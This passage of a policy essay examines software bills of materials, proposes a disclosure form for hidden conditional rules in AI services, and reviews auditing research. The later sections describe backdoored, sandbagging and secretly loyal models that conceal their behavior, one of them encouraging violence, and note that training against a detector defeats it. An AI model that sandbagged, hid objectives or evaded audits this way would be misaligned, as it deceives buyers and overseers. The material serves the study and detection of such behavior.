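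Many of the disagreements between tools come from design choices. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Syft, Trivy and cdxgen on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They gave each project a new lock file, which records the exact version of every component the project installs. Even so, Syft listed only 44% of the JavaScript components and Trivy 33%, while cdxgen listed 99%. Most of the difference came from components that only developers need. In one project, Syft reported all 2,249 components needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only to develop it. In projects with other kinds of JavaScript lock file, it reported both. The SBOM standards do not settle which components belong in an SBOM.

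When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that tools are accurate and consistent when they can read lock files. A careful commercial vendor has these files for its own product and can correct obvious gaps, so its SBOMs are probably much better than the worst of these figures suggest. But a vendor that runs a tool on its default settings and doesn't check the output could accidentally send a customer an empty list.

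GitHub generates SBOMs automatically for the code it hosts. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined these SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects in ten languages. None met all of the 2021 minimum elements, because GitHub never names a component's supplier. The other required fields were complete except for version numbers. Nearly 99% of the SBOMs for Swift projects gave a version for every top-level component, but only 30% of those for Python projects did.

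They also found that when GitHub's tool can't determine a component's version, it lists the component but omits everything inside it. This gap is hard to see because all the indirect components that remain have versions, so that part of the list looks complete. The Department of Commerce introduced its rule on "known unknowns" to prevent this kind of gap.

### Checking a list against the shipped software

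CISA dropped the old tolerance for mistakes because it thought the tools had improved since 2021. Wang and colleagues saw no such improvement between 2024 and 2025, though they did not test the 2021 tools. The 2026 guidance also provides no test for missing components. CISA says confirming accuracy, coverage and completeness is outside the guidance's scope, and suggests that organizations use sources such as open-source repositories or binary analysis tools, which examine the finished program instead of its source code.

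The new signature and hash fields do not fill this gap. TechInformed noted that neither validates the inventory as a whole. A vendor can sign an incomplete list, and the customer has no hash to check for a component the vendor left out.

Inspecting the software itself can reveal files that its package records don't explain. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes a tool that unpacks a product, lists its files and sets aside those the records explain. The tool was tested on popular container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. On average, 30% of an image's files were unexplained, and every image had some. The tool then picked out the unexplained files that the program would use or that looked like passwords or keys. These made up about 1% of all files, few enough for a person to review.

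These included login keys in an image from Jenkins, a widely used system for automating software work. The image's makers had accidentally put the same keys in every copy, so an attacker could have impersonated one of a customer's machines. The Jenkins team fixed the flaw, which was rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

Such an inspection cannot prove that a list is complete. Reddypalle and colleagues compared files with package records, not with SBOMs that vendors had sent to customers, and the percentages depend on which files they chose to ignore. Some products are also hard to inspect. Makers of extensions for a popular code editor often merge all their components into one compressed file, which removes the evidence of where each one came from. Customers who use an AI model on the vendor's servers can't do even this kind of inspection, because they have no file to examine.

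### Missing and outdated lists

Few developers publish an SBOM when nobody requires one. In *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found SBOMs that served a security, transparency or legal purpose in 152 of 26,823 open-source projects (about 0.6%). They excluded files that were only test data or research material. This is weak evidence about commercial vendors, because most open-source developers give their software away and have no customers who could insist on an SBOM.

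In a 2022 Linux Foundation survey, 412 organizations gave a more encouraging picture of SBOMs. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) reports that 76% were working on adoption, but the survey also found doubts about the industry's commitment and the value customers would get.

Longer interviews suggest that companies "working on adoption" had often made very little progress. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports on interviews with 61 practitioners at nine companies in the United States and Europe. Williams and Migues scored each company's progress on 73 security tasks from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 meant roughly that one team was trying out the task, and 1 meant that the whole company did it. The average score for delivering SBOMs to customers was 0.19. These companies had mature security groups and a particular interest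 in supply chains, so ordinary companies were probably further behind.

The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and practice has changed since then. TechTarget reported that large enterprises were calling for SBOMs and that suppliers such as Splunk regularly delivered them, even though regulation was unclear. Groups within the US Army had also experimented with putting SBOM requests into contracts.

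A vendor that delivers an SBOM must then keep it up to date. *On the Way to SBOMs* (2023), a study of developers' discussions, reports that developers found it hard to track components that constantly change. Reddypalle and colleagues followed several years of releases of Grafana, a program for displaying data. Files missing from the package records in one release often appeared there a few versions later, but by then new releases had added more unrecorded files, so the records never caught up. In a separate test, they found 57 Jenkins plugins that contained a different version of a component from the one their makers had declared. An SBOM based on such a declaration could list a safe version when the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

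The tools that generate SBOMs also make it unreliable to spot changes by comparing old and new ones. When Wang and colleagues compared each tool's 2025 output with its output from the year before, agreement on packages averaged about 50%. A customer could therefore see a long list of apparent changes in a product that had barely changed. For online services, CISA warns that issuing a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

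### Lists that nobody reads

In interviews by Williams and Migues, using SBOMs from suppliers scored 0.03, tied for the lowest score of any task. Under their scoring, this average means that one company had begun to try it and the rest had not. Williams and Migues write that interviewees may still have regarded SBOMs and similar documents as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), based on 17 interviews and a survey of 65 practitioners, also found that few organizations used the SBOMs they received. Both studies are old, and neither focused on government buyers.

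More recent claims come with less evidence. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) says end users who receive SBOMs "don't know what to do with them", but offers no data and concedes that without reporting nobody can know how widely organizations use them. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) summarizes earlier research that found low adoption, though some practitioners had used SBOMs to check licenses and assess security. Finance and healthcare groups also reported progress in producing and using SBOMs at an industry event that TechTarget covered, but these were the groups' own accounts.

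Ignoring an SBOM can be sensible, because acting on one takes a lot of work. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* reports a test in which researchers ran accurate SBOMs through a scanner for known flaws. In a manually checked sample, 92% of the alerts were false, mainly because the product never ran the faulty code. Analyzing which functions the program called removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Even if that analysis discarded no real alerts, about four in five of the remaining alerts would still be false. The analysis also requires the program's code, which an SBOM does not contain.

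Scanners can also miss real problems. Rosso et al. (2025) tested several on 16 realistic SBOMs and found that they may silently fail to look up some of the listed components. A vendor could then accurately disclose a vulnerable component and the customer would still see no warning. O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues (2024) found in *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* that the number of flaws reported for the same software varied widely with the tool and format used to make its SBOM.

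Medical devices are a good test of SBOMs because the FDA already requires them for many devices. Device makers find it hard to process the data from many SBOMs at once, and a hospital with a small security staff is unlikely to find it easier. In 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, published a white paper on reconciling inconsistent SBOM entries. It followed this with *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials* (2026), after consulting device makers and the companies that supply their tools.

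There is little evidence that SBOMs have helped in an emergency. Log4j is the usual example, but Balliu and colleagues, like many others, say only that the affected projects would have been easier to find and fix if they had published SBOMs. After another serious flaw, in the web framework React, became public in December 2025, Reddypalle and colleagues judged from the industry's response that organizations still had no established automated way to tell whether their software contained a given open-source component. They did not compare organizations that had SBOMs with those that didn't, so SBOMs may have helped the few that were ready to use them.

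### Accidents and excuses

An honest vendor can cause any of the four failures by accident, but they are not equally useful to a dishonest one.

| Failure | How it happens by accident | How a vendor could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| No list | No customer has asked, or the tool failed | Hard to exploit if the contract requires a list, because the buyer can see that it is missing |
| Errors | The tool's default settings leave components out | Omit an embarrassing component and blame the tool |
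| Outdated list | The product changes before anyone updates the list | Keep supplying a list from before an unwelcome change |
| Unread list | The buyer lacks staff or a working scanner | Disclose a problem where nobody is likely to look |

Reddypalle and colleagues point out that a vendor whose SBOM is missing components can plausibly blame the limits of its tools. Prado and colleagues tested three widely used tools on JavaScript projects and found that one listed three times as many components as another. A vendor that wanted a short list could therefore choose a tool that produces one, and truthfully name that tool. Prado and colleagues warn that once Europe's Cyber Resilience Act requires SBOMs, the choice of tool may lead to undetected violations.

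A contract can remove some of these excuses by specifying which kinds of component belong on the list and requiring the vendor to check the tool's output. Under the 2026 guidance, vendors should name the tool and its version, which helps a little because a buyer with access to the code can run the same tool again. Outdated lists need a different remedy, such as a deadline for updates and a date on every version.

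Buyers who never read an SBOM cannot blame the vendor for that, but the vendor has some influence over whether they can use it. A file with thousands of unexplained entries is harder to use than one that also identifies the flaws that affect the product. The vendor may benefit if the buyer gives up, because it can later say truthfully that it disclosed everything.

### Whether SBOMs helped anyway

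Supporters can argue that an SBOM is useful even if the customer never opens it, because the vendor has to inventory its own software to write one. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* claims that American developers have found SBOMs useful and would probably keep making them if the government stopped asking. This is plausible, but it is hard to attribute the benefit to the mandate. The companies that Williams and Migues studied scored 0.97 on using automated security scanners, many of which can now produce an SBOM, and companies had generally adopted their highest-scoring practices before supply-chain security became a priority. The requirement may have helped most at companies that weren't already keeping an inventory, but those companies are also the least likely to volunteer for interviews.

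A stronger argument for SBOMs is that they give outsiders something to check. Novikov and colleagues ran a free scanner on the 620 SBOM files they had collected and found 2,202 distinct known vulnerabilities in the listed components, without asking the developers for anything. Many of those flaws were probably harmless in practice, since such alerts are often false. But a customer who knows the specific flaw and component version can ask the vendor whether the product is affected and expect a clear answer.

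A written list also makes a vendor's mistake easier to prove. Reddypalle and colleagues could identify the 57 mismatched Jenkins plugins because the makers had declared which versions they used. If a vendor declares nothing, an inspector can still find a vulnerable component, but cannot show that the vendor misdescribed the product. With that proof, a buyer with a contract might be able to demand a correction rather than just complain. One capable customer or researcher can find the error and tell the others, so not every customer has to read every list.

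None of these studies compares security breaches or repair times at organizations with and without SBOMs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. SBOMs have probably helped software makers and security specialists more than ordinary customers. A large government buyer could benefit more if it paid a central team to process SBOMs for all its agencies, instead of leaving each contracting office to file the ones it receives.

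## What a disclosure form for conditional behavior would contain

No current SBOM format has a field for behavioral rules, so a central team that read every SBOM its agencies received would still learn almost nothing about hidden behavioral policies. Standards groups have extended the SBOM to AI, and vendors can now record a model's architecture, its training data and the electricity used in training. But a vendor would have to put a rule such as "if the user asks about designing AI chips, give a weaker answer" in a free-text field meant for something else.

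### What the AI formats can record

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in software bills of materials (SBOMs) because AI is software. Vendors can now list both in either of two file formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

SPDX, which a Linux Foundation project maintains, has many entries for how a developer built a model but very few for how a vendor runs it. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) defines 15 optional entries specific to AI, such as the type of model, its training settings and its test results. A separate section covers datasets. Vendors can report energy use, but SPDX has no entry for a system prompt or a guardrail (a measure that keeps a model's answers within limits).

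SPDX has two free-text entries where a vendor could describe a conditional rule, one for limitations and one for how the software uses the model. Anthropic could have described its original Fable 5 safeguard in either. A less candid vendor could leave both empty and still conform to the standard, and the buyer would not know whether the vendor had no rules or had skipped the question. SPDX also has an entry for the threshold used in a test, such as counting a prediction as positive when its probability exceeds 0.5. A vendor that listed its classifier as a separate AI package could give the classifier's error rate and threshold, but the buyer would still not learn what happens to a request that scores above the threshold.

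In January, SPDX (2026) put out a release candidate for version 3.1 for testing, which adds a section on online services. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists deployment configuration among the section's contents, and a router's settings might fit there. But SPDX says the section is for securing customers' data, managing risks from the provider and complying with regulations. Its designers were probably thinking of outages and data leaks rather than weaker answers for some customers.

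CycloneDX, a project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, goes a little further. Version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, lists prompt templates and safety guardrails as things to document. A prompt template is usually the pattern that arranges instructions and messages before they reach the model, so a vendor can supply it without revealing the instructions. Guardrails come under intended use, next to known limitations, and the model card described in OWASP CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* has no separate field for them. In GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer who tried to match an AI SBOM's required contents to CycloneDX fields could record guardrails only as a link to outside documentation, with the type "other".

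A vendor can state a condition indirectly in the model card. The published example, for an invented text-to-speech model, lists as a limitation that performance falls sharply in languages other than English. This is an if-then statement, but it describes a shortcoming rather than a choice. Test scores can also carry a "slice", a label for the kind of input tested, so a vendor could give one score for ordinary programming and another for work on pretraining. A buyer who saw a large gap would have good reason to ask about it.

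CycloneDX has an object called a condition, which determines whether a trigger should activate, according to HexDocs' *API Reference*. These triggers start steps in a workflow, such as building a program or training a model. A vendor could use a trigger to record that tests run whenever an engineer changes the code, but not to record that the finished model treats some questions differently.

Version 2.0 may come much closer. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* said it was due in fall 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. A vendor will be able to declare what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve, and to record separately what the delivered system does. A working group's draft, OWASP CycloneDX's *Blueprints (ABOM + BOB) Use Cases and Requirements*, sets out the idea and proposes a "Bill of Behaviors". The draft's examples come from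 network security, such as the internet addresses a program is expected to contact, but two of its points apply directly to AI services. It notes that configuration alters behavior, and that an absence of bad behavior in the record may only reflect the limits of the tools that looked for it.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published guidelines on what an AI SBOM should contain, whichever format a vendor uses. They list 50 voluntary elements, including 13 about models and 10 about datasets, but none for a system prompt. The guidelines mention input and output filters only as an example of a security control, alongside encryption. A vendor that described its "system data flow" might show that requests pass through a classifier before they reach the model, but would not have to state what the classifier detects.

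The working group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries might deal with autonomy through their own safety rules. An element for behavioral policies could meet the same objection, since many of these policies are safety measures. The French agency ANSSI expects the guidelines to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), so a later edition could add such an element.

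CISA's July 2026 *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* covers AI software and online services but contains little specific to either. It lists model cards and data cards as possibly useful but doesn't require them. Vendors can leave out files that are not code, though they may include security-relevant configuration files. A system prompt is ordinary text, so a vendor can omit it. For online services, CISA points out that the companies that write and operate the software share responsibility, and that how often to issue new SBOMs may need further work. It suggests vendors could provide snapshots through an API. A buyer could use the same method to retrieve the rules in force on the day of a disputed answer.

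| | Models | Datasets | Prompts | Guardrails | "If this, then that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Free text only |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Templates | Free text or a link | Free text, or scores by kind of input |
| G7 elements | Yes | Yes | No | As an example of a security control | No |
| 2026 minimum elements | As ordinary components | Not specifically | Optional, as configuration files | As ordinary components | No |

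### A form for one rule

This form is an illustration, and no agency or standards body has adopted it. It has 11 entries, and a vendor would complete one copy for each rule. The form would not need a new file format, because SPDX accepts extensions and CycloneDX lets organizations register names for their own properties.

The vendor would first state the rule's purpose, which helps a buyer tell a safety measure from a sales technique. A buyer can rarely check this, but a vendor that lies in a signed document takes a risk it could avoid by staying silent. The vendor would then list the trigger category, the stage where the rule acts, and the company responsible for that stage. It should describe the rule's effect by comparing the answer with what the same system would have produced with the rule switched off. It would also state whether users are told each time the rule acts, including users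 of products that other companies build on the service.

The vendor should give the share of traffic that a rule affects across all customers and estimate the share for this buyer, because a rule that is rare overall may affect one customer every day.

The form also needs to define the false positive rate. Suppose a service handles a million requests and its classifier flags 300, of which 60 were innocent. The vendor could truthfully report either that it wrongly flagged about 0.006% of innocent requests or that 20% of its flags were wrong. A buyer deciding whether to trust the classifier needs the 20% figure, and should ask for it explicitly because the vendor would prefer to quote the lower one.

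The entry on who can change the rule would give that person's job title and any review the change must pass. Every form also needs a date and version. The vendor would then describe its test evidence and list any known gaps. The vendor should mark each gap as unknown or withheld, as in a software bill of materials (SBOM).

### Two completed forms

The middle column below shows what Anthropic and news outlets have published about the original Fable 5 safeguard. "Blank" marks a point those accounts leave open. The reseller and its figures are invented. It sells business software, and it sells agencies an assistant built on another company's model.

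| Entry | Original Fable 5 safeguard | Reseller's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Avoid helping other developers build dangerous frontier models without comparable safeguards | Sell more of the reseller's own software |
| Trigger category | Requests aimed at frontier language-model development, such as pretraining pipelines and chip design | Requests to compare, recommend or choose business software |
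| Stage | Prompt changes, steering vectors and PEFT given as examples; method used in a particular case blank | System prompt, written by the reseller |
| Effect on the answer | Same model, less effective answer; size of the loss blank | Reseller's product comes first if it meets the need; rivals follow |
| User told | No | No |
| Share of traffic | Forecast of 0.03%, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations; this buyer's share blank | 4% overall, 11% for this agency |
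| False positives | "Very few" by Anthropic's account; figure blank | In 6% of triggered answers, the product named first did not meet the need |
| Who can change it | Anthropic; review process blank | Marketing manager, without review |
| Date and version | June 9, 2026; replaced within about two days | Prompt version 14, October 1, 2026 |
| Test evidence | Welfare checks on prototypes; accuracy of the trigger blank | 200 questions asked with and without the rule; own product first in 81% and 34% |
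| Known unknowns | Blank | Whether the model itself favors some suppliers (developer did not answer) |

Anthropic volunteered more about its safeguard than most vendors would, but it left out the information customers most need. An engineer who read everything Anthropic published would still not know whether the rule made an answer slightly less thorough or useless. Anthropic may well have had internal figures for accuracy and effect. A form would at least have required it to supply them, admit that it had none, or openly withhold them.

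The reseller's form is fuller because a line in a prompt is easy to test. Staff can delete the line, ask the same 200 questions again and count how often the assistant puts the reseller's product first. The last entry also shows the agency that this happened in 34% of answers even without the line. Nobody at the reseller can explain that figure because the developer will not answer questions about training. Few companies would want to sign this form, and many would probably remove the line from the prompt first, which would serve the buyer equally well.

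### Wording that a buyer can test

A vendor that wanted to keep such a line could describe it vaguely. "The service may limit some outputs" is true of every AI product on sale, and no answer could contradict it, because "may" allows for full answers as well as poor ones. The vendor could also say that it had warned any buyer who received a poor answer.

A testable entry for the Fable 5 safeguard, with invented figures, could read:

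"When a user asks for help designing or running the pretraining of a language model, the same model answers less skillfully without notifying the user. On our 200 test requests, graders passed 70% of answers with the rule off and 45% with it on."

A competent outsider could decide whether a new request fits that description. If the entry is accurate, a buyer who submits 200 comparable requests should see about 38% to 52% of the answers pass, allowing for chance. A result of 20% would suggest the rule is harsher than the vendor stated or that the buyer's questions were harder. The buyer cannot check the 70% figure this way because only the vendor can switch the rule off.

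The reseller might similarly write that its assistant "may highlight relevant offerings". A more useful entry would be "names our product first whenever it meets the stated need", which an agency could test in an afternoon.

A vendor could describe one narrow rule precisely and omit a broader one. Every set of forms should therefore come with an attestation that the vendor knows of no other rule that meets the threshold for listing. An honest vendor could sign this because it covers only what the company knows.

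### Cases near the boundary

Ordinary refusals should take up little of the list. A user who is refused help making a nerve agent knows it, and the vendor can cover thousands of such requests with one entry for chemical weapons. The list needs more detail on cases where the system refuses part of a request without saying so. A user who asks for ten weaknesses in a login page and gets the six the vendor considers safe to discuss may believe there are only six.

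Most tone instructions don't need an entry. "Be concise" applies to everyone, and "be gentle if the user seems upset" has a condition but doesn't change the substance of the answer. OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool about goblins is also harmless enough to omit. An instruction to sound confident whenever a customer asks about the vendor's security record does need one, even though it is nominally about tone, because it could change what the customer believes.

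A/B tests, in which a vendor gives randomly chosen users a different version of the product to see which works better, don't fit the form well. The trigger is a random number unrelated to the request, so two analysts can ask the same question and get answers from different models. A large vendor may run many of these tests at once, and a form for each would give the buyer too much paperwork. One entry could cover the whole program if it stated what the tests may vary, what share of the agency's staff they can include and how the agency can opt out. A test that swaps the model or weakens its answers would still need its own form.

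Vendors have the strongest case for secrecy about abuse controls, but a buyer seldom needs to know the exact wording that triggers one. The vendor can state that a classifier screens requests about virology, that flagged requests go to a weaker model and that the user sees a notice, and can mark the threshold as withheld. Anthropic's reason for keeping the Fable 5 safeguard silent was that users can probe a visible one. That is a reason not to notify the user at each answer, but a much weaker reason not to tell buyers in advance that the rule exists, and Anthropic did disclose the rule in advance.

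Training is harder to handle because it produces both policies and accidents. Anthropic's announced limit on Fable 5.2's AI research skills could go on a form with "weights" as its stage. But DeepSeek could not have listed its model's insecure code on any form if the company had never noticed it. A vendor can still state which conditions it has tested, for example that it compared code quality across 50 political topics in English and none in Chinese. If someone later finds an accidental behavior and the vendor confirms it, the vendor should add a form for it, because leaving the behavior in place is then a choice.

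### A threshold for listing, and an objection to it

These cases suggest that a vendor should list any rule or confirmed behavior that, under some condition, changes which model answers, or makes the answer weaker, less complete or more favorable to someone's interests than it would otherwise be. If users see a clear notice every time a rule applies, the vendor may group it with similar rules in one entry.

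The threshold deliberately has no minimum share of traffic. A 1% minimum would have exempted the Fable 5 safeguard, which affected less than a thirtieth of that share, even though 1% would sound reasonable to most purchasing officials. The threshold also has no exemption for safety measures, because a vendor could describe almost any restriction as one. A safety purpose may justify withholding details of a restriction, and it will often persuade the buyer that the restriction is good.

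The best objection is that the threshold depends on what counts as a weaker answer, which vendors would have to judge for themselves. Developers make many deliberate choices in training, and a large share are conditional. For example, a model may learn to leave out doses when a question about medicines seems to come from a child. The developer would call that answer better, but a pharmacist would call it incomplete. If every such choice counts, the list could run to thousands of entries and nobody would read it. But letting the vendor decide which ones count would make the buyer depend on the judgment of the company it was trying to check.

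Limiting the list to separate rules would help. An engineer can switch off a line in a prompt, a classifier or a routing condition, so the comparison with the rule switched off has a definite meaning. For training, the vendor could list only the behaviors it set as explicit targets and tested for. That would capture the limit on Fable 5.2 and leave out most of what a model absorbs from millions of graded answers. But it would give a vendor that disliked disclosure a reason to move a rule from the prompt into a vaguely specified round of training. The threshold would work well for rules in the software around a model and only moderately well for rules in the weights.

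### Who should see which entries

Vendors could disclose more if the form had separate versions for the public, the buyer and an independent auditor. The public version would briefly give each rule's purpose, trigger category, general effect and date, and say whether users receive notice. The buyer would receive more detail under a confidentiality agreement, including the wording of any prompt that carries the rule, the share of the buyer's traffic affected and the error rate. Only the auditor would receive exact thresholds and the phrases that trigger abuse controls, and the auditor could also run the service with the rule on and off.

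The form needs a public version because most people affected by a rule never see the contract. Academics who benchmark models, for example, could learn from a public line or two about a silent safeguard which scores to distrust. Publication would certainly embarrass the reseller, and other vendors might object for the same reason, but embarrassment is not a security risk. Customers would want to know about a rule that works only while they are unaware of it.

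Vendors will be tempted to mark everything auditor-only. A contract could prevent most of this by barring vendors from withholding a rule's existence or general effect from the buyer. There may be rare exceptions, such as a control built to catch one criminal group, where disclosing even the trigger category would warn the targets. In those cases, the auditor could confirm to the buyer that such a rule exists and does not affect the buyer's work.

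Even if the forms are confidential, authorized parties should be able to share them, as CISA recommends for SBOMs. An agency that found an incorrect entry could then warn other agencies.

The auditor's findings could go into the same file as the vendor's claims. OWASP CycloneDX has designed version 2.0 to record who made each claim, the method used and a level of confidence, and to let a supplier and an auditor disagree within one document. A vendor might write that 5% of its classifier's flags are wrong, and an auditor might enter 25% after testing it. The agency would see both figures before it renewed the contract.

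## Experiments on finding behavior the vendor did not list

An auditor can correct the error rate a vendor gives for its classifier only if the vendor listed the classifier. A vendor with something to hide is more likely to leave the rule off the form, so the auditor has to look for it without knowing it exists. Researchers study this problem by training a model to misbehave under some condition and asking people or other AI models to work out what it does. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how often the search succeeds. Nobody can measure that on a commercial model, because at best only the vendor knows what hidden behavior the model has.

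### Teams that searched without hints

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, whether or not this helped the user, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). They had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. One team's failure is weak evidence, but customers of commercial AI services have no more access than that team had.

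A harder contest later that year more closely resembled the original Fable 5 safeguard, because the hidden behavior was deliberately poor work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, had one team prepare five models for another to investigate. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

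A group of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two weakened models and wrongly identifying all three unweakened models as weakened. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

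The team trying to detect the weakened models did so badly partly because the other team had trained those models to copy the answers of a model that really was weaker, so their mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. In an easier practice round, reading transcripts and varying the prompts had mostly worked, although one weakened model went undetected.

In the most useful result, retraining on a single correct example of the test task restored both weakened models to full performance. But retraining sometimes improved models with no hidden weakness too, so an improvement did not prove that anything had been hidden. A buyer who can retrain a model might therefore be able to remove a hidden weakness without establishing that it existed. That would satisfy an engineer who only needed the model to work, but it would not help a contracting officer who wanted to terminate the contract.

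### What the auditor knows beforehand

Contests between people are expensive, and the same players can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained every model not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

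The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the suspect model's activations did slightly worse on average than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

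One of the 14 behaviors was a policy of treating some customers differently. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, presumably because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator followed the clue. With this tool, it found the behavior in 14 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another. A customer of a finished chatbot normally can't make it write the user's messages.

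Good evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that identifies recognizable concepts in a model's activations found several related to programming contests. The investigator saw them but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

An experiment on a narrower behavior shows how much an audit's success depends on what the auditor already suspects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favor one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, and almost never when the condition was absent or the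 user favored a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five sets of handwritten prompts, which differed in how much the auditor knew. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties never found it, and neither did one who knew the condition that activated it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favored, the detection rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each rate is rough because it comes from only 30 answers.

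If this holds for commercial models, a list of the vendor's owners, investors and advertising partners could help an auditor more than a list of sensitive topics, because it would at least suggest whom a hidden rule might favor. But even knowing both the politician and the condition did not settle whether a model had been trained to be loyal. An automated auditor with that information drew out the behavior in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but it got similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training.

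The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. An AI monitor that read random samples could pick out the examples that taught the loyalty, though less precisely when those examples made up a smaller share of the data. A vendor could run this check on data from its own suppliers and staff. A buyer would need the data, which GSA's contract clause doesn't require vendors to hand over.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

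Research on triggers goes back to a 2024 Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The next question was whether someone with the model's files could recover the phrase.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can often find a backdoor's trigger, the phrase that sets off the hidden behavior. Language models tend to memorize some of their training examples. Given only the markers that format a conversation, a backdoored model tends to reproduce fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings from these fragments and tests them. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't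 need the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, according to Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble when the output varies, as with insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in this harder case the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches the model through a vendor's programming interface cannot use it.

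Khilar's own method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what the later training changed, and measures how strongly that change acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Most high-scoring tokens score highly after any training, so the method compares each score with scores from several harmless retrained versions of the same model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

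The method stops working if the trainer knows about it. Khilar trained eight more models with a penalty for any trace the method would detect. The method recovered none of their triggers, although the backdoors worked as well as before. An auditor who published this test would therefore tell a dishonest vendor how to pass it. The method also requires the original model, and a developer that trains its own model from scratch has no reason to give a buyer an earlier copy.

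Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models. Their simplest search tried roughly 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor they report. This test was easier than a real audit, because an auditor would not normally have the real trigger on the list. They also tried three sophisticated searches that were not given the trigger, and none of them found it.

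Those searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model drop its restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor. On one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behavior, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not meaningful. An auditor who finds a string that makes a model misbehave has therefore found a weakness, but has not shown that anyone put it there.

Hughes and colleagues considered one of their backdoors the stealthiest because it had no trigger phrase. The models became negative about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, however the user referred to him. An auditor searching through tokens will miss such a rule unless they already suspect that it concerns that person. Most policies a vendor might want to hide also depend on a subject or a type of customer, since a vendor gains nothing from a sales rule that applies only when a user types a code word.

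The table sorts the results by what the auditor had. The researchers counted success differently, so the rates cannot be ranked against one another.

| Auditor's access and knowledge | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs; beneficiary unknown | Lamerton and Roger | 0% of answers revealed the loyalty |
| Inputs and outputs; beneficiary known | Lamerton and Roger | 0% to 17% |
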